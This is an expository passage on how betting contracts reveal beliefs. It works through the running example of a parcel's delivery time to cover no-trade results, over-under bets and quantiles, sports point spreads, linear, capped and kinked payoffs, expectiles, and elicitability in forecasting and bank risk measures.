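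Morris worked out what happens when both bettors reason like this. Two people disagree about whether a Republican will win an election, and each receives a private hint. An outsider sets the price, and the bet goes ahead only if both accept. In one case the first person starts at 75%, the second starts at 25%, and the ticket costs $0.50. If the first person's hint is neutral, he still believes 75% and would buy if he ignored his opponent. But the second person bets against the Republican only when her hint is unfavorable, and allowing for that lowers his estimate to exactly 50%. He therefore wants to bet only if his hint is favorable.

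With hints of this kind, the two never bet at any price unless one person's starting odds are more than four times the other's. If Ann's odds were 7 to 3 and her neighbor's 2 to 3 before the hints, they wouldn't bet, because her odds are only 3.5 times his, even though their probabilities are 30 percentage points apart. Two people who start from the same opinion never bet, whatever hints they receive.

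So someone with one exact probability may refuse both sides of a bet over a range of prices. Morris proved that this range is well behaved only if the strength of the hints varies smoothly. In another of his examples, each person gets a hint that is either good or bad and is right two times in three. A man who started with a probability of 5/6 and received a bad hint will buy the ticket at $0.70 and at $0.55, but not at $0.60. At $0.70 his opponent would bet against him after either hint, so he learns nothing from her acceptance and stays at 71%. At $0.60 she accepts only after a bad hint, so her acceptance lowers his probability to 56%, which is below the price.

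The economist Truman Bewley rejected this explanation of why people with different opinions don't bet more, because he found it hard to reconcile with how fond people seem to be of their own decisions. Morris concedes that people also avoid bets with unknown probabilities in experiments where nobody can exploit them. He suggests that they are applying a sensible habit where it doesn't help. As a test, he proposes that a person probably does dislike unknown probabilities if their refusals can be explained only by assuming that opponents know something different each time.

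One answer to the problem is "bet or update", a rule used among rationalists, an online community whose members like to settle arguments with money. Anyone who receives an offer that looks profitable must either accept it or change their probability until it stops looking profitable, but they don't have to offer both sides of a bet on every belief. If Ann says 70% and the neighbor offers her the ticket for $0.40, she must either buy it or lower her probability to 40% or less in response to his offer.

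The rule is useful for catching exaggeration. A pundit who gives a candidate a 99% chance should be willing to risk $500 to win $10, since the expected gain is 0.99 × $10 − 0.01 × $500 = $4.90. Refusing suggests that the pundit doesn't believe 99%, or no longer does.

But there are innocent reasons to refuse. The pundit may have a better price available on a prediction market, or may not think $4.90 is worth the trouble of collecting. Not having $500 to spare is a weaker excuse, because the pundit can propose a smaller bet at the same odds. Ann may also suspect a trick she can't identify, perhaps in the wording of the ticket. She has then changed her view of the ticket but not of the parcel, so she can consistently refuse while still thinking a slow delivery is 70% likely. This seems to me the best objection, because it means a refusal need not reflect her beliefs about the delivery.

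Another complaint is that the person offering the bets will offer only those that suit them, and may even offer a slightly bad bet to mislead. One suggested fix is to require Ann to choose a side only when somebody offers her both sides at the same price. She would then have the opponent's role in de Finetti's bet, and the other person would take the risk of naming the price, which few people volunteer to do.

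Even when the rule works, it measures a different belief from the one de Finetti wanted. If Ann refuses the ticket at $0.40, that shows at most that her probability is now 40% or lower, not what it was before the neighbor spoke.

### Measuring a range without an opponent

Removing the opponent helps in finding out how vague a belief is. The penalty that de Finetti later used for exact beliefs is a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that it is smallest on average only when the forecaster states the probability she actually believes. But Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, showed that no rule with a single number as its score can do the same for a lower and an upper probability.

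Schervish and colleagues instead keep the ordinary scoring rule for single forecasts and ask which forecasts would be acceptable to a person who has several probabilities for the same event. Suppose the person trusts two couriers equally. One says the chance of a slow delivery is 60% and the other says 80%, and the person doesn't want to average them. Which forecasts are acceptable then depends on how the person makes decisions.

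- Under **E-admissibility**, a forecast is acceptable if it is the best one according to at least one of the probabilities. Only 60% and 80% qualify, so the acceptable forecasts match the person's set exactly.
- Under **maximality**, a forecast is acceptable unless some rival does better according to every probability. A forecast of 70% now qualifies. The first courier would prefer something lower and the second something higher, so no rival beats it for both. Everything from 60% to 80% is acceptable.
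- Under **Γ-maximin**, the person chooses the forecast whose worst expected penalty is smallest, which leaves a single number. With a squared-error penalty it is the point in the range closest to 50%, so here it is 60%.

The first two results hold for every strictly proper scoring rule, but the third depends on the rule the experimenter picks. For someone whose range is 40% to 80%, the squared-error penalty gives 50%, while another strictly proper rule in the paper gives about 57.7%.

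Schervish and colleagues prefer E-admissibility because mixing two opinions can create beliefs that nobody holds. In their example, two experts agree that events A and B are independent. One gives them probabilities of 40% and 20%, and the other gives 60% and 80%. An equal mixture of the two opinions gives A a 50% chance, which rises to 56% if B happens, so the events are no longer independent.

An experimenter can learn from these results which forecasts the person would accept, but the scoring rule rewards only one of them, so the person has no reason to list the rest. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) offers a framework for getting people to report sets of beliefs honestly, despite the impossibility results for deterministic scoring rules.

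Another solution uses an urn whose contents are only partly known. In a standard comparison, the experimenter finds the known mixture of red and blue balls at which a person is indifferent between betting on red and betting on the event. If the person has a range of probabilities for the event, that mixture depends on both ends of the range and on how much the person dislikes not knowing the odds. Repeating the comparison for the opposite event gives only two equations for these three unknowns.

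Abdellaoui, Colo and Hill (2026), in *Eliciting Multiple Prior Beliefs*, solve this by making the urn vague too. For the person who says 60% to 80%, the matching urn holds 100 balls, of which at least 60 are red, at least 20 are blue, and the other 20 could be either. The person should be indifferent between betting on a slow delivery and betting on red, and between betting against a slow delivery and betting on blue. The dislike of unknown odds affects both sides of each comparison equally, so it cancels out.

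They tried the method in three experiments. In the first, subjects bet on the color of a chip from a bag after seeing some sample draws. Their probability ranges shifted with the colors drawn and narrowed when the sample was larger. The other two experiments used natural quantities, such as the minimum temperature in Paris on a winter day. Most subjects had a range instead of a single probability. In the bag experiment, the ranges were generally similar to those subjects stated when asked directly, though the stated ranges tended to be wider when subjects had plenty of information.

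## The over-under bet on a number: a step payoff reveals a median or another quantile

So far the opponent has mostly traded tickets with Ann at prices she named in dollars. To get an answer measured in days, the experimenter can instead ask her for a threshold, using the **over-under bet** familiar from sports betting.

1. Ann names a number of days.
2. The opponent picks "over" or "under".
3. Whoever is wrong pays the other $1. If the parcel takes exactly the number of days Ann named, nobody pays.

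For someone who picks "over", this is a step payoff like the one in the earlier bet on more than 4 days.

If Ann names 2.5 days and her opponent picks "over", she believes the opponent has a 70% chance of winning, so she expects to lose $0.70 − $0.30 = $0.40. If she names 3.5 and the opponent picks "under", she believes the opponent has a 60% chance of winning, so she expects to lose $0.20. The table shows her expected loss at several thresholds when the opponent picks the side that is worse for her.

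| Threshold | Under | Tie | Over | Worse side for Ann | Her expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 0% | 30% | 70% | Over | $0.70 |
| 2.5 days | 30% | 0% | 70% | Over | $0.40 |
| 3 days | 30% | 30% | 40% | Over | $0.10 |
| 3.5 days | 60% | 0% | 40% | Under | $0.20 |
| 4 days | 60% | 20% | 20% | Under | $0.40 |
| 4.3 days | 80% | 0% | 20% | Under | $0.60 |

Her safest answer is her median, 3 days. She still expects to lose $0.10 with that answer, because the outcomes on either side of it have chances of 30% and 40%. If she named her mean of 4.3, she would expect to lose six times as much. If the parcel could arrive at any moment and no single moment had a noticeable chance, it would be equally likely to arrive before or after her median, and neither bettor would expect to gain.

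As with the ticket, a different answer can pay better if she can predict which side her opponent will take.

### Why the length of a customs delay doesn't matter

Suppose Ann learns that customs would hold the parcel for 100 days instead of 10. Her mean rises to 22.3, but every figure in the table stays the same, because 10 and 100 are both above every threshold in it.

This can be an advantage, because Ann can still answer well if she has a good idea of how often customs stops a parcel but no idea how long it keeps one. Gneiting notes another advantage: if someone rescales a quantity in a way that keeps its order, its quantiles rescale the same way. Suppose a late parcel's cost to the shop doubles every day, from $4 after 2 days to $8 after 3, $16 after 4 and $1,024 after 10. The median cost is $8, which is also the cost of the median delivery time. The mean cost is $211.60, but a parcel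 that took the mean delivery time of 4.3 days would cost only about $20.

Someone can win most over-under bets and still lose heavily when the payoff depends on how far off they are. With the 100-day customs delay, a person who always takes "under 4.5 days" wins 80% of the time. If the same person agreed to pay $1 for every day beyond 4.5 and collect $1 for every day short of it, they would lose $17.80 per parcel on average. According to *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (2019), the difference between the two kinds of bet can be marginal when outcomes follow a bell curve, but it grows when extreme outcomes account for much of the average. When extremes matter that much, a good record on yes-or-no forecasts may even be a bad sign.

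Traders choose between the two kinds of bet for this reason. The options blog Moontower describes a driver who boasts of getting somewhere in 30 minutes and a listener who bets that it will take longer. If the loser pays a fixed sum, the driver can safely accept a threshold of 30. If the bet pays $1 a minute, a long delay from a bad accident on the road could cost the driver a lot, so the blog suggests asking for a threshold of about 35.

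### Unequal stakes

The two sides do not have to risk the same amount. Suppose "over" wins *a* dollars if the parcel takes more than *t* days and loses *b* dollars otherwise, so that a tie counts as a loss. Let *F*(*t*) be Ann's chance that it takes *t* days or less. The expected value of "over" is

*a*(1 − *F*(*t*)) − *bF*(*t*) = *a* − (*a* + *b*)*F*(*t*).

This is zero when *F*(*t*) = *a*/(*a* + *b*), so the threshold at which she is indifferent is the quantile for that share. With equal stakes the share is 50%, which gives the median. If "over" wins $3 or loses $1, the share is 75%. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, derive the same rule for a bettor who can only accept or refuse. He should take "over" exactly when this quantile is above the threshold.

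Moontower's driver and listener could haggle over the odds instead of moving the threshold from 30 minutes. If they agree to trade "at 40% probability", the driver risks $60 to win $40, and 30 minutes is fair if it is the 60% quantile of the driving time.

To trace out Ann's whole distribution, the experimenter can repeat the bet with different stakes. For each set of stakes, the experimenter offers her "over" at 0 days, 1 day, 2 days and so on, and notes the first threshold she refuses.

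| "Over" wins | "Over" loses | Share *a*/(*a* + *b*) | Ann first refuses at |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $3 | 25% | 2 days |
| $1 | $1 | 50% | 3 days |
| $3 | $1 | 75% | 4 days |
| $9 | $1 | 90% | 10 days |

The first row shows that she gives at least a 25% chance to 2 days or less. The experimenter could try stakes between those in the first two rows and would find that her answer changes from 2 to 3 once the share passes 30%, the height of the first step in her cumulative distribution.

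The experimenter can also fix the number of days and vary the stakes to learn how likely Ann thinks it is that she will wait that long or less. At 3 days, Ann is indifferent when "over" wins $3 and loses $2, so she puts the chance of waiting 3 days or less at 3/(3 + 2) = 60%.

These two approaches are equivalent in theory, but people answer them differently. *Belief Elicitation with Multiple Point Predictions* (Eyting and Schmidt, 2019) compared them in a laboratory using five quantities. One group divided probability among intervals that the experimenters had chosen. The other group made several predictions of the same quantity, with different charges for guessing too high and too low. This method works like a large bundle of over-under bets with the same stakes, one at each threshold, and it follows the same *a*/(*a* + *b*) rule. In the paper's example, a person who expects to need 10 days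 for a project might say 12 if being late is worse than being early, and 8 if being early is worse.

The interval group was overconfident, giving distributions that were too narrow. People who made predictions did not have this problem, and they finished faster. But their predictions were biased for some quantities, and the intervals worked better for people who knew little about the subject. Eyting and Schmidt suggest that such people take the experimenters' intervals as a hint, in which case some of their accuracy came from the experimenters.

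### Point spreads

American bookmakers run over-under bets on the margin of victory. *Betting with a Point Spread* (Whelan, 2026) gives the example of a basketball game between the Orlando Magic and the Washington Wizards with a spread of 7.5 points. A bet on Orlando pays off only if Orlando wins by 8 or more. A bettor on either side risks $110 to win $100. Like Ann, the bookmaker names the threshold, usually called the line, and the public picks sides. When a player gets injured, the bookmaker usually moves the line and leaves the odds alone. Bookmakers take similar bets on the total points scored.

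*What Can Betting Markets Tell Us About Investor Preferences and Beliefs?* (Moskowitz and Vasudevan, 2020) describes the spread as a bet on the median outcome. Because of the extra $10, though, the line has to differ slightly from the median for either side to be profitable. For someone betting that the margin will be over the line, *a* is 100 and *b* is 110, so the line has to be below the 47.6% quantile. Someone betting "under" needs it to be above the 52.4% quantile. *A statistical theory of optimal decision-making in sports betting* (Dmochowski, 2023) proves this and advises bettors to avoid any line in between, since both sides lose money there on average.

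Dmochowski also checked how close real lines come to the median. He sorted 5,412 National Football League games from 2002 to 2022 into 21 groups by spread and compared each spread with the median margin in its group. The spreads explained 86% of the variation in the medians, and for total points the figure was 79%. The table shows five of the groups. A positive spread means the bookmaker favored the home team.

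| Spread | Median margin | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3 | 0.0 to 2.4 |
| 3.5 | 3.4 | 1.8 to 4.9 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 0.2 to 4.5 |
| 7 | 7.8 | 5.9 to 9.7 |
| 10 | 7.6 | 5.9 to 9.2 |

The interval contains the spread in 18 of the 21 groups. The exceptions are spreads of 3, 5 and 10, where the line overestimated the home team's chances. But the intervals are several points wide, and Dmochowski calculates that a line only one point from the median would give a bettor a profit of about 2 cents per dollar. So lines are close to the median, but 20 years of football are not enough to show whether they are close enough to rule out profitable bets.

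Betting returns support the same conclusion. In 36,609 basketball and football games, Moskowitz and Vasudevan found no strong relation between how heavily bookmakers favored a team and the return on betting on it against the spread. If lines were regularly too high for strong teams, bets on those teams would have done worse. Krieger and Shank (2026), in *Do Sportsbooks Accurately Price Money Line Odds?*, found that betting $110 against the spread on every football favorite lost an average of $4.50 a game, while betting on every underdog lost $3.11. At the usual odds, underdogs would produce that difference by beating the line only about 0.7 percentage points more often than favorites.

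Still, a bookmaker who can predict the public has a reason to leave the median, just as Ann does with her neighbor. The economist Steven Levitt argued in 2004 that bookmakers do this. Suppose 70% of the money always goes on the favorite. With the line at the median, the bookmaker keeps about 4.5% of the money staked. If he raises the line until the favorite covers it only 47% of the time, he keeps about 6.8%. Dmochowski (2026), in *The Profit-Bias Identity in Sports Betting*, shows that he gains from this only if the public leans toward the side he has made less likely to win, assuming the public's choices carry no information about the result. There is a limit to how far he can move the line, because bets on the underdog now win 53% of the time, slightly more than the 52.4% a shrewd bettor needs to break even.

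Dmochowski looked for this in 1,139 baseball games. Baseball bookmakers keep the line at 1.5 runs and change the payouts, so their odds reveal a probability instead of a median. The public strongly preferred favorites, yet the probabilities implied by the odds differed from the actual results by only 0.5 percentage points on average, a gap well within chance. The bookmaker kept 5.2% of the money, compared with 4.4% from commission alone, and that difference could also be due to chance. The data can't rule out a tilt of up to 3.7 percentage points toward the side the public liked.

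### Ties, gaps and lumps

Refunding ties can move the safest answer away from the median. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to 2 days, 42% to 3 days and 48% to 4 days, so the median is 3. At a threshold of 3, a result of 3 days is a tie, "over" wins 48% of the time and "under" wins 10%, so the forecaster expects to lose $0.38. At 3.5, "under" wins 52% of the time and "over" wins 48%, so the expected loss is only $0.04 and 3.5 is the best answer.

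If a tie counts as "under", naming 3 days is as good for Ann as naming 3.5. If it counts as "over", naming 3 gives her opponent a 70% chance of winning, and her best whole number is 4. An experimenter who doesn't state the rule can't tell whether an answer of 4 reflects a belief about the parcel or a guess about how ties count.

Refunds also affect how much bettors lose. In soccer, bookmakers offer whole-goal lines, which refund the stake if the result lands exactly on the line, and half-goal lines, where that can't happen. Quarter-goal lines split the stake between the two nearest of these lines, so a bet at 1.25 is half at 1 and half at 1.5. Whelan reports that the average odds are about the same on all three, although a refund is better than a loss. Bettors lose least on whole-goal lines and most on half-goal lines, apparently because they overlook the refunds.

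Gaps between outcomes cause a different problem. If "over" wins $4 or loses $1, the bet reveals Ann's 80% quantile, which can be any number from 4 to 10. Two forecasters who share her beliefs could therefore answer 5 and 9. Small changes in belief can also produce big changes in the answer. If Ann raised her chance of a customs delay from 20% to 21%, her 80% quantile would be 10 days, and if she lowered it to 19%, the quantile would be 4 days.

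A median needs a careful definition when a single outcome can have a large probability. Ohio State University's *Eliciting a Median*, a sample screen for experiments, defines it as a number with at least a 50% chance of a lower score and at least a 50% chance of a higher one. Taken literally, this leaves Ann without a median, since she gives only 30% to less than 3 days and 40% to more. The definition has to include the number itself on both sides. Ann gives 60% to 3 days or less and 70% to 3 days or more, so her median is 3 days.

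The screen's payment rule does not have this flaw. Healy describes it as a list of choices with no opponent. For Ann, each row offers a choice between $8 if the parcel takes at least a certain number of days and a 50% chance of $8. She prefers the bet on the parcel in the rows for 1, 2 and 3 days, where its chances of winning are 100%, 100% and 70%. From the row for 4 days, where its chance is 40%, she prefers the 50% chance. The experimenter pays her for one row picked at random, so a false answer can only leave her with a choice she likes less. Her switching point is her median, whatever the gaps between outcomes, and replacing 50% with another chance gives another quantile. Both options pay the same $8, so her attitude to risk doesn't matter either.

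People still have to know what a median is. Healy reports an experiment in which the correct median was 60 points. Among people answering alone, 69% got it right with this list, 84% with a scoring rule, and 74% when they received no details about the payment. On an easy question about a probability, at least 92% were right in each case. One pair discussing the median over chat worked out that the median of 0, 50 and 100 would be 50. Since the middle score was 60, they settled on 55.

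## Rotating the step: linear, capped and kinked payoffs reveal a mean or something in between

An over-under bet pays the same whether the parcel beats the threshold by an hour or by a month. On a graph, the payoff is flat, jumps at the threshold and is flat again. If we rotate the vertical part clockwise about its midpoint, the jump becomes a slope, so a bettor who is only just right wins only a little. As we keep rotating, the flat parts move off both ends of the graph, and the payoff becomes a straight line through the threshold. During this rotation, Ann's fair price moves from near her median of 3 days to her mean of 4.3 days.

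### The straight line

The bet at the end of the rotation is a **linear contract**, the earlier straight-line bet at a price of Ann's choosing. She names a number of days *m*, her opponent decides who buys and who sells, and the buyer's payoff in dollars is *X* − *m*, where *X* is the delivery time in days. By Ann's beliefs, the buyer expects

0.3(2 − *m*) + 0.3(3 − *m*) + 0.2(4 − *m*) + 0.2(10 − *m*) = 4.3 − *m*.

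This is zero only when *m* is 4.3. If Ann names 4, the opponent buys and she expects to lose $0.30. If she names 5, he sells and she expects to lose $0.70. The linear contract costs her nothing on average when she is honest, whereas the over-under bet cost her $0.10 on average even at her best answer.

At a fair price, one side can still win more often than the other. At 4.3 days, the buyer loses $2.30, $1.30 or $0.30 in the first three cases and wins $5.70 if customs stops the parcel. The seller therefore wins four times out of five, but on average the loss on the fifth bet equals the total gain from the other four.

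The seller's possible loss also has no obvious limit. If customs held the parcel for 100 days, a seller at 4.3 would owe $95.70. It is easy to accept that Ann is indifferent to risk when a bet can cost her a dollar, but harder to believe it here.

### A line made of steps

A straight-line payoff is a sum of small step payoffs. Suppose you hold ten tickets. The first pays $1 if the parcel takes more than 0 days, the next pays $1 if it takes more than 1 day, and so on up to "more than 9 days". If the parcel takes 4 days, the tickets for 0, 1, 2 and 3 pay, which makes $4. Together, the tickets pay $1 for each day the parcel takes, up to 10 days.

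| Tickets | Number | Chance that each pays | Value to Ann |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 0 days, more than 1 day | 2 | 100% | $2.00 |
| More than 2 days | 1 | 70% | $0.70 |
| More than 3 days | 1 | 40% | $0.40 |
| More than 4 days up to more than 9 days | 6 | 20% | $1.20 |
| Whole stack | 10 | | $4.30 |

The sum is 2 + 0.7 + 0.4 + 6 × 0.2 = 4.3, which is again her mean. If parcels could arrive at any hour, the stack would need 24 tickets a day, each paying a 24th of a dollar. Dividing the day more finely brings the staircase as close to the line as we like. For any quantity that cannot be negative, the mean is the total area under the curve that gives the chance of exceeding each threshold.

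The stack also shows why Ann's fair price is 4.3. The buyer of *X* − *m* wins on every threshold above *m* that the parcel passes and loses on every threshold below *m* that it doesn't reach. At *m* = 4.3, Ann expects the buyer to win 5.7 × 0.2 = $1.14 on the thresholds between 4.3 and 10. She expects the buyer to lose the same amount on the thresholds below 4.3: $0.30 from 2 to 3 days, $0.60 from 3 to 4 and 0.3 × 0.8 = $0.24 from 4 to 4.3. The over-under bet uses only one threshold from this stack, the one at the price.

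### Stopping the rotation part way

Suppose the tilt stops early. The buyer wins or loses $0.50 for each day between the outcome and *m*, but never more than $1, so the payoff goes flat once the gap reaches 2 days. If *m* is between 3 and 4, only the customs case reaches the limit. Ann's fair price then solves

0.3 × (2 − *m*)/2 + 0.3 × (3 − *m*)/2 + 0.2 × (4 − *m*)/2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.

Doubling every term gives 2.3 − 0.8*m* + 0.4 = 0, so *m* = 2.7/0.8 = 3.375. This would be her mean if customs took 5.375 days, 2 days more than the price. The cap moves the far outcome in to the edge of the slope and leaves the others unchanged.

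The cap in the table is the gap, in days, at which the payoff goes flat, so a wider cap lets more of the customs delay count toward the payoff.

| Cap | Ann's fair price |
|---|---|
| 0.1 days | 3.03 |
| 0.75 days | 3.25 |
| 1 day | 3.20 |
| 2 days | 3.375 |
| 4 days | 3.875 |
| 5.7 days or more | 4.30 |

The price falls from 3.25 to about 3.17 as the cap widens from 0.75 to 1.17 days. Over that range, a wider cap adds equally to the buyer's loss on a 2-day delivery and to the gain on a customs delay, and Ann thinks the 2-day delivery is more likely. After that, the price rises steadily. Once the cap reaches 5.7 days, no outcome lies beyond it, so the bet is equivalent to a linear contract.

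Taggart (2021), in *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss*, calls the fair price of such a capped bet the **Huber functional**, after the statistician Peter Huber, who studied the symmetric case in 1964. Taggart proves that it tends to the median as the cap shrinks to zero and to the mean as the cap grows without limit, which expresses the rotation algebraically.

He also proves that it depends only on beliefs about outcomes within the cap's distance of the price. For Ann's price of 3.375, those are outcomes from 1.375 to 5.375 days. Her price, like her median, stays the same whether customs takes 10 days or 100. But she has to consider how likely 2, 3 and 4 days are and how far each is from the price, which she hardly needs to do for the median.

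A sloped payoff can also give a single answer where a step allows many. With a step, Ann's 80% quantile can be any number from 4 to 10. Suppose that "over" wins $4 or loses $1 for each day of difference, up to 3 days. At 7 days, she expects to win 0.2 × $12 = $2.40 and to lose 0.8 × $3 = $2.40. These amounts are equal only at 7, so anyone with her beliefs would give that answer.

Taggart works at Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, which had been asking its forecasters for a single maximum temperature without defining which one it wanted. Its staff could say which mistakes the public minded more. Five errors of 1°C were better than four perfect forecasts and one error of 4°C. An error of 9°C followed by a perfect forecast was better than errors of 8°C and 4°C, because errors of 8°C and 9°C did much the same damage to the Bureau's reputation. The Bureau compared absolute error, squared error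 and the Huber loss, which grows with the square of the error up to a threshold, here 3°C, and by a fixed amount per degree after that.

| Average penalty | Five errors of 1°C | Four perfect forecasts, one error of 4°C | One error of 9°C, one perfect forecast | Errors of 8°C and 4°C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | 1 | 0.8 | 4.5 | 6 |
| Squared error | 1 | 3.2 | 40.5 | 40 |
| Huber loss | 0.5 | 1.5 | 11.25 | 13.5 |

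Only the Huber loss ranks both pairs the way the Bureau wanted. The forecast that minimizes it on average is the capped price.

Capped payoffs also arise without anyone designing them. Taggart's example is Hannah, who sells ice cream from a cart at a stadium. Her sales rise with the temperature until the cart is empty. On a cold day, she can lose no more than the wages and the stadium fee, because unsold ice cream goes back to the freezer. She should open when her capped price for the temperature is above her break-even temperature. In two years of Sydney forecasts, someone with a break-even temperature of 30°C would have done better following the Bureau's meteorologists than its automated system, while for break-even temperatures below 28°C the choice hardly mattered.

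### Another use of rotation

The statistician Nozer Singpurwalla also rotates the graphs of de Finetti's bet, but flips them instead of tilting them. In *"Adversarial Stress Testing" of Lifetime Distributions* (2020), a manufacturer and a customer bet on whether an item will last for a required time. Turning the manufacturer's graph 180° about the horizontal axis gives the customer's, since one side's gain is the other's loss. Singpurwalla treats two people whose graphs do not match in this way as adversaries.

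Singpurwalla also changes the shape of the payoff. He calls the step "unjust" because the manufacturer earns the same for an item that barely meets the requirement as for one that lasts far longer. He therefore keeps the flat loss below the threshold but lets the payoff rise with the item's lifetime above it, which rotates only half the graph.

A simple version charges the buyer $1 if the parcel takes less than *m* days and pays $1 for each day beyond *m*. Ann's fair threshold is 6 days, where the buyer has an 80% chance of losing $1 and a 20% chance of winning $4. If the contract paid $2 a day, her fair threshold would be 8. Doubling the rate in a linear contract doubles both gains and losses, so the price stays at 4.3. With the half-tilted payoff, Ann's answer depends on both her beliefs and the terms of the bet, so an experimenter would need to know the exact terms to learn anything from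 it.

### Different slopes for gains and losses

The line can also have a kink at the price. Suppose the buyer receives $1 for each day above *m* but pays $2 for each day below it. Ann's fair price is between 3 and 4, and it solves

0.2(4 − *m*) + 0.2(10 − *m*) = 2 × [0.3(2 − *m*) + 0.3(3 − *m*)] × (−1).

The left side is 2.8 − 0.4*m* and the right side is 1.2*m* − 3, so *m* = 5.8/1.6 = 3.625. At that price, the buyer expects to be over by 1.35 days and short by 0.675 days, a ratio of two to one.

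This price is an **expectile**, which the economists Whitney Newey and James Powell introduced in 1987. The expectile at level *α* is the price at which *α* times the expected gain equals (1 − *α*) times the expected loss, with both measured in days. When losses count double, *α* is 1/3. When gains and losses count equally, *α* is 1/2 and the expectile is the mean. Unequal rates move the answer from the mean to another expectile, just as unequal stakes in an over-under bet move it from the median to another quantile.

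| Gain per day | Loss per day | Level | Ann's quantile | Ann's expectile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $3 | 25% | 2 | 3.32 |
| $1 | $2 | 33.3% | 3 | 3.625 |
| $1 | $1 | 50% | 3 | 4.30 |
| $3 | $1 | 75% | 4 | 5.93 |
| $9 | $1 | 90% | 10 | 7.81 |

An expectile depends on how bad the far outcomes are as well as how likely they are. If customs took 100 days, Ann's price with double losses would rise from 3.625 to 13.67, but her 33.3% quantile would still be 3.

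Capping the payoff can move the price from the expectile past the quantile at the same level. Taggart shows this with an exponential distribution, which describes the wait for something equally likely to happen at any moment. If the average wait is 1 hour, the 70% quantile is about 1.20 hours and the 70% expectile about 1.35. With a cap of 0.6 hours, the price is about 1.14 hours, lower than both.

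Expectiles were known for lacking an intuitive meaning until Ehm and colleagues gave them one in terms of tax. In their example, an investor named Eve can put a fixed sum into a start-up in return for an uncertain amount later. She pays tax on a profit and may be able to deduct a loss. If the tax office takes half of any profit and allows no deduction, she keeps $0.50 of each dollar of profit but bears all of each dollar of loss. Losses then count twice as much as profits, so she should invest only if the 1/3 expectile of the return is above the sum she puts in.

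Suppose Ann could pay $4 for something that returns as many dollars as the parcel takes days. Before tax, she expects to gain $0.30. After tax, her 20% chance of a $6 profit is worth 0.2 × $3 = $0.60, but her expected loss is still 0.3 × $2 + 0.3 × $1 = $0.90. She should turn it down, as her price of 3.625 implies. If she could deduct losses at the same 50% rate, she would expect to gain $0.15, and the most she should pay would again be the mean.

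People can also weigh losses more heavily than gains. *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles* (2025) describes people who accept a gamble only if its expected gains exceed its expected losses by a fixed factor. If such a person had Ann's beliefs and a factor of two, they would buy an ordinary linear contract only at 3.625 or less and sell it only at 5.25 or more.

Someone who does not mind losses but gives 37.5% each to 2 and 3 days and 12.5% each to 4 and 10 would have the same buying price, 3.625, because it is their mean. The paper interprets this as a game against an imagined opponent, Nature, who shifts the probabilities toward disappointing outcomes. From the buying price alone, an experimenter could not tell a dislike of losses from a belief that the parcel will come soon. Asking for the selling price as well would help, since someone who does not mind losses would buy and sell at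 the same price.

### Which features a payoff can draw out

Gneiting shows that no payoff can reveal some features of a belief. A feature is **elicitable** if some penalty, depending only on the stated number and the outcome, is smallest on average exactly when the forecaster states that feature. Means, quantiles and expectiles are elicitable, and Taggart adds the Huber functional to this list.

For several features of a distribution, Gneiting also lists a function whose expected value is zero exactly when the stated number is right. The functions for the mean, quantiles and expectiles are the payoffs of the bets Ann has been pricing. For the mean, the function is the stated number minus the outcome, which is the seller's payoff from a linear contract. For a quantile it is a step, and for an expectile it is a kinked line.

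Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is a simple feature that no payment can reveal. Suppose a payment did reward honest statements of variance. Someone who is sure that the parcel will take 2 days has a variance of 0, so if it takes 2 days, saying 0 must pay more than saying anything else. The same goes for someone who is sure of 10 days. Someone who thinks 2 and 10 days are equally likely has a variance of 16, but they will say 0 because it pays more in both cases.

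Kent Osband's general test is that if two sets of beliefs share a value of some feature, any mixture of them must share it too. The mean passes, because mixing two sets of beliefs that both have a mean of 4.3 gives a mean of 4.3.

No payment can elicit Ann's variance from one number about one parcel, but an experimenter can find it by also asking her to price a linear contract on the square of the delivery time. Her fair price for that contract is 0.3 × 4 + 0.3 × 9 + 0.2 × 16 + 0.2 × 100 = 27.1. Subtracting the square of her mean leaves 27.1 − 18.49 = 8.61, her variance. If she expected two parcels, held the same beliefs about each and thought their delivery times were independent, one contract would be enough, because a ticket paying half the squared difference between the two times is worth her variance.

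Asking for the whole distribution avoids the need to choose one feature of it. *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting* (2021) follows the statistician Glenn Shafer in treating a stated distribution as an offer to sell any payoff at its expected value. If Ann publishes her four probabilities, a skeptic can spend $1 on five tickets for a 10-day wait and collect $5 if customs stops the parcel. A skeptic who keeps multiplying their money through such bets has evidence that the distribution is wrong.

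Elicitability matters to banks because they have to forecast how bad their losses could be and then check the forecasts against what happened. Many report a quantile of their losses, which does not depend on the size of the losses beyond it. Conditional value-at-risk, the average of the worst outcomes, does depend on their size, but it fails Osband's test. Suppose one parcel will certainly take 4 days, and another has a 50% chance of taking 2 days, a 25% chance of 3 and a 25% chance of 5. The slowest half of the cases averages 4 days for each parcel. But for someone who thinks a parcel is equally likely to be of either kind, the slowest half averages 4.25 days.

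Expectiles are appealing, according to *Estimation risk in conditional expectiles* (2026), because they are the only risk measure that is both coherent and easy to check in this way. A risk measure is coherent, in a sense unrelated to de Finetti's, if it obeys four rules, one of which is that pooling two positions never adds risk. An expectile of losses obeys all four at levels of 50% and above. A bank that adopts an expectile can check it, but loses the plain statement that a quantile allows, such as "we expect to lose more than this one week in a hundred".

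### Skill at yes-no bets and exposure to real payoffs

The writer and former trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb argues in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* that researchers use yes-no questions as a stand-in for decisions that work very differently. He tells a story about a trader who, when asked by a manager, says that the market will go up. The manager is furious to find that the trader has bet on a fall. The trader thinks that the market will probably rise a little but might fall a lot, so betting on a fall has the higher expected value. Ann is in the same position when she says that the parcel will probably take 4 days or less and then buys a linear contract at 4.

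Extra uncertainty can even move the values of the two kinds of bet in opposite directions. In one of Taleb's examples, a quantity has a lopsided distribution, called lognormal, whose mean stays fixed while its spread grows. If the mean is $100 and the spread parameter is 1, the chance of ending above $100 is 31%, and outcomes above $100 contribute $69 of the mean. Raising the parameter to 2 cuts the chance to 16%, which roughly halves the value of a yes-no bet on "above $100", but it raises the contribution to $84.

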